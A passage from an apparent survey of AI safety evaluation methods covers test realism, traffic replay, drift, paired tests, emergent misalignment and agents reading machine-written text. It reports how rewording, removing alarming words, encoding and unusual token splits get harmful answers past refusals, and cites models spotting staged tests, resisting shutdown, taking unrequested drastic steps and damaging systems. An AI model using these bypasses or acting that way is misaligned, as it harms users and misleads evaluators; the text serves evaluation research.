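Kissane and colleagues measure a "realism win rate", the share of pairs in which an AI judge picks the staged transcript over a real one as more realistic. At 50%, the judge can't tell them apart. Giving Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% on coding tasks that tempted the model to cheat, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the same resources left the rate near zero, but rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%.

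Newer models have made the problem harder. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the simulator draft several versions of each action and a copy of the tested model criticize and compare them. This raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Running the model inside a real coding agent's software also helped. But in re-creations of 50 real coding sessions, neither technique alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the models were still detecting something artificial in the environment even when the task was ordinary.

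The extra realism also changed the test results. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, because the more realistic scenarios no longer contained the blunt provocations that had triggered such steps. Some scenarios also drifted from their purpose, especially with GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the realism gains persisted among scenarios that kept their purpose, but evaluators using the technique should check that each test still measures what it was written to measure.

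### What replayed traffic leaves out

The main OpenAI study covers only part of OpenAI's production traffic. It used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attachments, API traffic (which comes from other companies' software), and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A company that builds on the API therefore can't use these rates for its own product, which has different system prompts, users and documents.

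The method also can't reliably measure rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends red-teaming and targeted tests for rarer behavior. A later section covers other techniques for estimating such rates.

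Past conversations also differ from the ones a new model will have. Each prefix contains the old model's replies and the requests that people thought worth making to it. A more capable model will attract new requests, and a new tool will bring in text that no earlier conversation contained. The method also simulates only one reply, so it can't show how a conversation develops once users react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

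Coding agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, programs and network services that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tool results, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator four aids:

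- the original run, so that it could return the recorded result when the new model made the same tool call
- a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A second model, also based on GPT-5.4, saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four. Guessing at random would give 50%. A stronger detector might still find differences. The sample included only runs for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. Employees' work also may not resemble customers' work.

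Simulation is more reliable when it compares two models on the same inputs, since flaws in the environment affect both. OpenAI later ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as for GPT-5.6 Sol. That ratio is probably more reliable than either model's rate alone, though it still applies only to internal work.

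### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's logs. The best-studied substitute is WildChat, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by giving free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their conversations. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of them, then compared the rates of misbehavior in those replies with the rates in real traffic.

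The predicted rates correlated with the real ones at 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat also identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, when chance would give 50%. These results are useful given that the WildChat data was two to three years old, but an evaluator should report the predictions as rough magnitudes, not precise rates.

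Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and hurt detection of concealed uncertainty the most. WildChat's conversations are a bigger weakness, because about two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest.

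Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97). This is odd, because Petri stages high-stakes situations and WildChat consists mostly of everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether everyday misbehavior predicts the high-stakes kind or whether Petri's overall score also mostly reflects everyday failures. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is no evidence about high-stakes behavior.

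### Noticing drift and deciding when to retest

Traffic keeps changing after a test. In Williams and colleagues' data, the typical rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from updates to system prompts and other adjustments, so not all of it reflects drift in the inputs. It is still a reason to test on the most recent traffic available, as the researchers now suggest, and to include the sample's dates in the claim.

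An evaluator can detect drift by keeping the tested sample and comparing it with a fresh random one every few weeks, using the counts and similarity scores described above. Two samples from the same week will also differ slightly, and that difference is the baseline for judging later differences. A small new class of inputs, such as the encoded requests in the earlier example, will hardly change the average similarity, so it helps to keep a separate count of any kind of input that was missing from the test.

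To test whether the drift matters for safety, the evaluator can run the same model on the old and new samples. The judge, settings and everything else in the measurement must stay the same. If the failure rate then differs by more than chance would explain, the inputs are responsible. OpenAI, for example, could not check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real traffic because it had since changed its simulation pipeline too much.

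Some changes should trigger a retest before they take effect, without waiting for drift to show up in the data:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version | Recent traffic, replayed with the new version |
| New system prompt or safeguard | The existing test inputs, in the new configuration |
| New tool, data source or group of users | Inputs of the new kind, since old traffic contains few or none |
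| New AI judge or judging instructions | Old replies, graded again so that the rates stay comparable |
| Serious failure that no test predicted | New tests built around that failure |

The evaluator should choose the threshold for flagging a change in a measured rate in advance and allow for false alarms. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI flagged changes that had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, without correcting for the number of categories. An evaluator tracking 20 categories this way could expect up to two false alarms per comparison even if nothing had changed. A second sample is an easy way to check a flagged change before acting on it.

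The last row of the table has recent precedents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring it. Anthropic similarly found, in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added new tests, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. In both cases, rerunning the old tests would probably have produced the same reassuring results.

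## Testing the same request in other forms

A test set contains only some of the forms a request can take, but an evaluator can test other forms without collecting new requests. In a paired test, the evaluator changes the form of each request while keeping its meaning, then compares the model's responses to the two versions. Because the meaning is the same, a consistent difference in outcome comes from the form. An evaluator who compared a plain benchmark with an unrelated set of encoded requests could not draw that conclusion, because the encoded requests might be for more harmful things.

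Let $b$ be the number of requests on which the model fails only in the new form, and $c$ the number on which it fails only in the original form. Across $n$ requests, the failure rate changes by

$$\frac{b-c}{n}$$

Requests with the same outcome in both forms cancel out. If the form made no difference, each of the other $b+c$ requests would be equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$. The exact McNemar test uses this to calculate how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

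The same arithmetic works for refusals. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) divided harmful requests into an instruction, such as "write a script", and a harmful task, such as "exploit vulnerabilities", and translated one or the other. A DeepSeek chat model refused 12 requests only when the instruction was in Spanish and 2 only when the task was. Over 190 requests, that is a difference of 5.3 percentage points, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 1.3% of the time. But the researchers had planned six comparisons, and the result was not statistically significant after they corrected for that number. For Mistral Small 4, which they added later, the split was 28 to 2, a difference of 13.7 points that remained significant after correction.

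A paired test depends on rewrites that keep the request's meaning. Zhou and colleagues had a model check this and kept a request only if all nine of its versions passed every check. That left 190 of 300 requests, including none of the 45 about copyright and only 3 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm, so the results hardly cover those subjects. Settings can also affect some forms more than others. With responses limited to 1,024 tokens, one model reached the limit in 10% of its responses, and that share varied by 6.8 percentage points between forms. The researchers raised the limit to 4,096.

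The evaluator should put harmless requests through the same changes. If a model misreads or refuses encoded harmless questions as often as encoded harmful ones, the encoding has changed how the model handles text in general. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) uses 312 harmful and 312 harmless prompts for this kind of comparison, testing refusals when software compresses a prompt before the model processes it. Zhou and colleagues had only 50 harmless requests, too few to show whether the effects they found were specific to harmful ones.

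### Natural rewording

The mildest way to change a request is to reword it in ordinary language. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025) started with the 100 harmful questions in the benchmark JailbreakBench. For each one, they generated about 1,000 paraphrases and about 1,000 related questions. A model wrote the related questions by working backward from harmful answers. The researchers neither told the model to get around safeguards nor used the tested models' responses to improve the questions.

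GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the 100 original questions when it produced its most likely response. But at least one paraphrase got a harmful answer for 67 of the questions, and at least one related question did for 89. Repetition alone doesn't explain this, because asking each original question 100 times with some randomness in the responses produced a harmful answer for only three questions.

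These are close to worst-case figures, and the averages are much lower. About 2.2% of paraphrases and 3.6% of related questions succeeded. With so many attempts per question, an occasional judging error can record a failure where there was none, so a stricter count is better evidence. At least ten paraphrases succeeded for 38 questions, and at least ten related questions succeeded for 68. The paraphrases are closer to a paired test, since the related questions contain details taken from the harmful answers.

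Older models did worse on the original questions. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 29 of them and Mistral 7B to 35. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models on the benchmark's questions. If so, a perfect score on those questions partly reflects that training and is weaker evidence of how the models handle other wordings.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found a much larger effect when they removed overtly alarming language, such as "steal" and "without getting caught", from benchmark requests. The table shows the average share of requests that ten models answered harmfully.

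| Benchmark | Original requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The rewriting also moved real people and institutions into invented settings, such as a game world, and a model might reasonably be more lenient about a game. The figures therefore measure the effects of the new wording and the new setting together. Golchin and Wetter counted an answer to a rewritten request as harmful only if an AI judge found it both unsafe and usable in the real world, but the judge was GPT-5.1, which had also rewritten the requests. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they probably don't explain the whole effect, since no model answered fewer than 70% of the rewritten requests harmfully on any of the three benchmarks.

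Golchin and Wetter also found that AdvBench is very repetitive. Only about 11% of its requests counted as unique at a similarity threshold where nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems did. A model that has learned to refuse a few stock phrasings could therefore score well on much of the benchmark.

Both studies used fluent inputs that a person could have written. The false assumption may therefore be that inputs resemble the benchmark, and a claim about "human-written requests" would still be too broad. A claim about direct requests in the style of AdvBench would be easier to defend.

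### Misspelled, disguised and encoded requests

Minor spelling errors can also weaken refusals. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) tested harmful requests with eight random character substitutions. The open model OLMo-2-7B gave unsafe answers to none of the original requests and 19.5% of the misspelled versions.

Heavier changes can reduce the number of harmful answers, but for a less reassuring reason. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* tested 300 harmful requests, 50 in each of six categories such as cybercrime and harassment. A language model wrote the requests, and a script put each one into six other forms, making 2,100 prompts including the originals. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters responded once to each prompt, giving 10,500 responses.

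Each response received one of four labels. It was labeled harmful help if the model understood the request and gave usable assistance, and safe if the model understood but gave none. It was labeled a comprehension failure if the model misread the request, and indeterminate if it couldn't be judged, for example because it was empty. Simple rules labeled the short refusals and empty responses, and an AI judge that could see the original request labeled the rest.

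| Form | Harmful help | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% |
| Added emojis | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% |
| Look-alike Cyrillic letters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% |
| Digits for letters | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% |
| Mixture of changes | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% |
| Base64 encoding | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% |

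Encoding requests in Base64 reduced the rate of harmful help from 22.87% to 0.13%, mostly because the models failed to understand the requests rather than because they responded safely. The models had given harmful help in response to 343 plain requests. When the same models received the same requests in Base64, 299 of the responses were comprehension failures, 10 were indeterminate and only 34 were safe.

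Pairing also shows when a request gets harmful help only after its form changes. Only two encoded requests received harmful help, both from Gemma 2 9B, which had responded safely to the same two requests in plain text. With look-alike letters, 136 of the 343 harmful answers disappeared, but 46 new ones appeared where the plain-text answer had not been harmful. The overall rates show only the net drop of six points.

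Mistral 7B gave 273 of the 343 harmful answers to plain requests, so the pooled figures mostly reflect that model. Adding emojis raised its rate of harmful answers from 91% to 98.7%, but reduced Gemma 2 9B's rate from 12% to 0.3%. Gemma's reduction came entirely from an increase in safe responses. An average over these models would be a poor estimate of how any one of them behaves.

### When incomprehension counts as safety

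A score that counts only harmful answers will count a model as safe when it fails to understand the request. This is acceptable for some purposes, since someone who asks for malware and gets an irrelevant answer has not obtained any malware. But the result holds only as long as the model can't read requests in that form. A more capable model might decode the request and comply, even if it refuses plain requests as reliably as the old model did.

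This is an inference, because the study did not follow any model as it became better at reading Base64. Gemma 2 9B is a partial counterexample in the study's own data, since it misread only 16% of the encoded requests and responded safely to 83% of them. A model that reads Base64 better may therefore refuse more often, give more harmful help, or both, and an evaluator can find out only by testing the new model.

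The harmful share among understood requests still makes the encoding look protective, at 0.4% for Base64 and 22.9% for plain text, but the two percentages describe different mixtures of models. Mistral 7B supplied most of the harmful answers in plain text, but it misread 97% of the encoded requests and so is almost absent from the Base64 figure.

Zhou and colleagues encountered the same difficulty. In a separate check, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to state what each partly translated prompt requested, and it recovered both parts for 70.4% of the prompts. When they compared only understood requests, a difference of 5.3 points became 4.6 for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. They treat these figures only as a check on the main result, because the form affects which requests remain in the comparison. It is safer to report every outcome as a share of all requests and to present the comprehension check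 separately.

Refusals and harmful help also need separate scores, since a model can decline less often without helping more. AI judges may be less reliable at scoring harmful help than refusals. In an audit of 185 responses, Zhou and colleagues' main AI judge agreed with the human reference labels on refusal in 182 cases and on harmful help in 178.

Technical faults can also look like safety. The four-outcome study also tested GPT-OSS 20B, which returned nothing for all 300 encoded requests and would have scored perfectly on a count of harmful answers. When the researcher reran 46 prompts from the affected part of the test without a limit on response length, the model responded to all of them. The main results therefore exclude it.

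The study has other limits:

- Each model responded only once to each prompt, so some differences between paired responses are random.
- There were no harmless requests, so the results can't separate a general difficulty with reading from something specific to harmful requests.
- The models were small, and at least four of the five ran in a compressed 4-bit version that may have made them worse at reading.
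- Most of the new forms also added emojis or a question frame, so the results apply to each form as a whole.
- The AI judge probably overcounted comprehension failures. A human who checked 29 of these labels on the three hardest forms confirmed 19, and considered six of the responses safe and two harmful.

The last point makes the 65.60% figure uncertain, but the error rate would have to be much higher for most of the 299 comprehension failures to be safe responses.

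### Identical text, unusual tokens

The most controlled change of form keeps the text the same and changes only how it is split into tokens. Software normally splits a text in one standard way, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. For example, "cat" could be one token, or "c" followed by "at". Since the text is identical, its meaning can't have changed, so any difference in behavior must come from the split.

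Unusual splits of text into tokens occur when developers replace or trim a model's vocabulary after training. An attacker can also choose them, but only by submitting tokens directly, which usually requires a model whose weights are public. A claim about a chat website that accepts only text can reasonably leave such attacks out.

Models read unusual splits surprisingly well. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

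| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that performed better on normal text also kept more of their performance. Base models partly understood the text too, but they seemed to treat it as misspelled and continued in the same style, producing nonsense. Models became able to respond fluently when developers trained them to follow instructions.

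Those results are for English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that random splits reduced average performance by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Performance fell less in English than in languages such as Basque and Hungarian. Larger models did somewhat better, with the loss on math problems falling from 21% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 16% for one with 14 billion. A comprehension check in English may therefore overestimate comprehension in other languages.

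These two studies measured comprehension, while Wolf and colleagues measured safety. With standard splits, OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe answers to the harmful requests they tested. With random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens, it gave unsafe answers in 22.8% of attempts. Splits chosen by a search, which a later section covers, raised the rate to 40%. OLMo-2-7B had been the weakest of Zheng and colleagues' three models at reading random splits, but it read them well enough to give harmful help.

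To see what had changed inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. One detected whether a request was harmful, and the other identified its topic. The table shows both probes' accuracy on harmful requests.

| Probe | Standard splits | Random splits | Searched splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 100% | 60% | 32% |
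| Topic | 76% | 57% | 59% |

Random splits weakened both the harmfulness signal and the topic signal. The search weakened the harmfulness signal much further than random splits did, but weakened the topic signal by about the same amount. The model could therefore still represent what a request was about while losing much of the signal associated with refusal. When the researchers artificially restored that signal for 80 requests that had drawn unsafe answers, the model refused 79% of them. This is good evidence that a model can understand a harmful request and still fail to refuse it, though the probe results come from a single model.

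Training can fix much of the problem. Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B to respond to unusual splits as it did to standard ones, which reduced the success rate of splits found by search from 40% to 2%. Training on harmless requests alone reduced it only to 31.5%, so the training set had to include harmful ones. The training also reduced the rate of unsafe answers to misspelled requests from 19.5% to 1% or less, even though it had not included spelling errors. It lowered accuracy somewhat on ordinary benchmarks and helped less consistently against other attacks, so a developer who fixes one form still has to test the others.

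### Contexts that resemble the training data

A model can also behave well on standard test prompts and badly when the context resembles its training data. This can happen after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without warning the user. Earlier research found that such training can lead to much broader bad behavior, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers can try to prevent it by mixing harmless examples into the training data.

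Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether this works in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" When the question ended with "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

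The format of a prompt can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the code in its training data, 22.3% were.

Another approach is to train on harmless data afterward. When the initial training used only insecure code, 10,000 harmless examples lowered the rate under the coding prompt to 0.41%. That is a large improvement, but still about ten times the rate on standard prompts.

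Developers also use inoculation prompting, adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior look requested. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model did not.

Even good training examples may cause this kind of problem. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on well-behaved examples increased misbehavior, mainly in the subject area of those examples. Llama-3.2-3B misbehaved on 31.2% of privacy tests after training on privacy examples, compared with 13% after training on safety examples. The paper warns that general alignment tests may miss such a narrow effect.

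The researchers created these models for their experiments, so the results don't show that any released model has such a weakness. They do suggest which variants to include in a paired test. A developer who discovers a faulty batch of training data can rewrite the standard questions to match that batch's format and subjects, then compare the answers. Outside evaluators rarely know what the training data contained, but they can still vary the topic, output format and system prompt.

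## Testing on text written by machines

A paired test usually changes the form of a request that a person typed. But an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, mostly reads text that its user didn't type, including files, search results, error messages, its own earlier output and sometimes reports from other agents. A claim tested only on typed messages could fail on this text because safety training never included text in that form, because models treat machine-written text differently, or because the text carries information that a human reviewer wouldn't notice. The evidence is stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

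### What an agent reads

*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) analyzed 857 Claude Code sessions from a single heavy user, covering 15 software projects over about four months. Tool results made up 79.4% of the conversation by bytes, the model's own text 12.7% and user text 7.9%. Claude Code also sends a system prompt and tool descriptions with every model call. In five sessions that Mason examined more closely, descriptions of tools the agent never used took up 20% of everything sent.

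The share written by a person may be even lower than 7.9%, because about two thirds of the sessions belonged to subagents. The main agent starts a subagent to handle part of a task and normally gives it its instructions.

Other kinds of work look similar. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), which covers agents that develop research ideas, tool results supplied 76.5% of the characters, the agents' own reasoning 21.4%, and everything else about 2%. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also found that tool results took up the largest share in real sessions with newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) counted model calls in 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers. In an average session, user messages triggered 8.9 calls and tool results triggered 73.6. The median call reread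 about 119,000 tokens of history and added 875 new ones.

These figures measure how text reached the model, not who wrote it. A tool result can be a log or a file that a person wrote years ago, and file contents made up 75% of all tool output in Mason's data. None of these studies separates the input by author. The machine-written part is probably growing, though, because agents now write code that other models may later read. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers of public projects who had opted in, and found that agents wrote 55.3% of the code lines that ended up in those projects.

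We lack good figures for messages between agents. Claude Code handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of the sessions in Baumann and colleagues' data. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues found that a subagent's report added about 1,700 tokens to the main agent's input when an open Qwen model worked on software tasks. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) describes how messages between agents accumulate in a shared history that later agents have to read, but doesn't establish what share of the input they make up.

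Tests tend to contain less machine-written text than real work does. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four benchmarks. The runs averaged 19,000 to 62,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark and model, while real sessions in two public collections averaged 99,000 and 140,000. In the benchmark runs, the agents later referred to only 27% of the tool output they had read, but the rest stayed in their input. A test that supplies only the relevant lines of a file therefore leaves out most of what an agent would have in its input.

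An evaluator who samples inputs from logs also has to include the subagents' own logs. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) reconstructed ten weeks of one engineer's work and found that the main sessions' logs undercounted subagents' tokens by a factor of ten. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of messages and tool results from their public data to protect privacy, so outsiders can use the data to set a test's length and structure, but not its content. SWE-chat includes that text.

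### Requests in an unfamiliar format

The refusal training sets described earlier pair typed requests with refusals. If a developer's set contained nothing else, the model would refuse a harmful request in a log or another agent's message only if its training generalized. Current models may or may not have this weakness, and the public evidence is indirect. Dubiński and colleagues showed that format can matter, but in models they had trained on bad behavior. At least one developer, Anthropic, tests text of this kind. In its test of malicious instructions hidden in material that Claude Opus 5 was reading, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded.

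To test whether a safety claim holds for machine-written text, the evaluator should keep the text in the same place and change only how it is written. For example, the same tool could return the same delivery records once as a paragraph of prose and once as JSON. Moving a request from the user's message into a tool result changes its meaning as well as its form, because a user's message is an instruction and a tool result is information. A model that follows the request in the user's message and ignores it in the tool result is behaving correctly.

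### Preference for model-written text

There is better evidence that models respond differently to text from models and text from people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then saw one human and one model description of each item, in both orders, and chose which to recommend or buy. The table shows how often GPT-4's text was chosen.

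| Text | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

Laurito and colleagues tried to keep the content equal. For products, they gave the models a list of features extracted from the human description. For papers, they gave the models the full text and limited them to roughly the length of the human abstract, because the models' abstracts would otherwise have been two to three times longer. For films, they gave the models only the title and year, so differences in content could explain some of the film result.

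The human figures are weak because they come from 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text. The gap between people and models also depends on which model wrote the text. For film summaries written by GPT-3.5, people chose GPT-3.5's text 57% of the time and models chose it 56% of the time. All five models are now several generations old.

It is unclear why the models preferred this text. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that the texts weren't labeled as human- or AI-written, so the models may not have been reacting to AI authorship itself. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues note that the human texts were real product descriptions and abstracts, which experts typically write, so poor human writing is a less likely explanation. Whatever the cause, a shopping agent that treated sellers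 fairly in a test with human-written offers might still favor sellers who had a model write theirs.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed 21,828 of the choices to see whether each model especially favored its own writing. The estimated extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be zero. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point preference, but it can't rule out one of 2 or 3 points. The general preference for model-written text remained, and every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Replacing one company's model with another's would probably not have removed this general preference.

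An agent that rereads its own notes may be a different case. Żatuchin also reanalyzed a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one model-written passage. The models did favor passages more strongly when they had written them, but they favored passages from related models almost as much. A model's own passage also tends to match the answer the model would give without any passage. With only four models, the experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from these other explanations.

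A model's choices need to be tested directly because they can differ from its stated preferences. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), most models' answers expressed more trust in human experts than in algorithms, but the same models favored the algorithm when they had to choose between the two.

None of these experiments measured refusals or harmful actions, so they don't show whether a model is more likely to follow a harmful instruction when another model wrote it.

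### Traits passed on through training data

Machine-written text can also affect a model in ways that a human reviewer couldn't predict from reading it. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". The output never mentions cats. They then fine-tune a "student" model on these sequences. The student sometimes acquires the trait, and may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favorite animal.

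Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma-3-4B. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's weights may have less to worry about. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

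The student acquires the trait by training on the numbers, not by reading them in a prompt, so these experiments are not evidence that an agent picks up traits from a log or another agent's message. They do weaken the claim that training data is safe because reviewers found nothing harmful in it. A developer who trains a model on another model's output should repeat the safety tests afterward, even if the data looks meaningless. Training a second student on numbers from a version of the teacher without the trait would show whether any change comes from the trait or just from training on numbers.

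### Harm from harmless instructions

Some safety claims assume that a harmless request leads to harmless actions. This assumption matters most for computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) searched for ordinary requests that lead such agents to do damage. In one case, the user wanted to set up a remote-login account with limited privileges. The agent turned on password login for the whole machine, which made every account easier to attack.

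The researchers started from 66 harmless tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-use agents. For each task, a model proposed plausible harms and reworded the instruction slightly to make them more likely, for example by leaving a constraint unstated. Three models checked that the new wording was realistic, had a safe interpretation and didn't ask for the harm. This produced 361 rewordings. An agent then carried out each one, and if nothing harmful happened, a model revised the wording and the agent tried again, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the share of rewordings that eventually led to harm when GPT-5 was the reviser.

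| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several apps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues counted only tasks on which the agent had done no harm in five runs with the original instruction. The Opus figures come from two random samples of 60 rewordings without that filter, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the agents. An AI judge rated most of the harms low or medium in severity. About a tenth of the rewordings led Haiku to cause harm rated high or critical.

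The percentages are also somewhat too high, because people who checked a selection of the flagged harms confirmed only 79.5% of them. The figures come from a search in which between 69% and 86% of the successes required at least one revision, so they don't estimate how often ordinary users would see harm. But they show that five clean runs with one wording are weak evidence about other wordings a user might plausibly choose. Other agents have the same problem. When the researchers gave 117 human-verified rewordings to seven other agents, three times each, between 35% and 54% of the rewordings caused harm at least once, depending on the agent.

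### Test prompts written by models

The main attraction of having models write test prompts is the low cost, which means an evaluator can afford many versions of a task, each aimed at a particular risk. The 361 rewordings cost only a few hundred dollars to produce. Checking the prompts matters as much as writing them. When Jones and colleagues removed the quality check from the search, the prompts became less realistic and less successful at causing harm. The three models that judged quality agreed only moderately, so selecting prompts with a single judge would have been unreliable.

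There is little direct evidence on how model-written prompts differ from real ones. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with only one older model, GPT-4o, on one task, and found hints of bias and a lack of depth in the model's text and judgments.

A model told to write "realistic coding requests" could easily produce too many tidy, self-contained programming tasks. In SWE-chat, real users of coding agents corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent's work in about half of all turns. Some gave vague instructions and left the decisions to the agent, and others changed their goal partway through. Baumann and colleagues contrast this with benchmarks, which provide complete instructions at the start. Users also asked the agent to explain existing code (18.2% of prompts) more often than to write new code (12.1%).

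*Trace2Eval* (2026) shows how to check whether test tasks resemble real requests. It drew 20,000 random traces of coding-agent traffic from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. It labeled these by type of task, usage scenario, technical domain and the user's role, then selected 129 test tasks with a similar distribution. It found that SWE-bench, a widely used software benchmark, focuses more on debugging than real requests do. An evaluator can label model-written prompts the same way and write more of whatever is missing.

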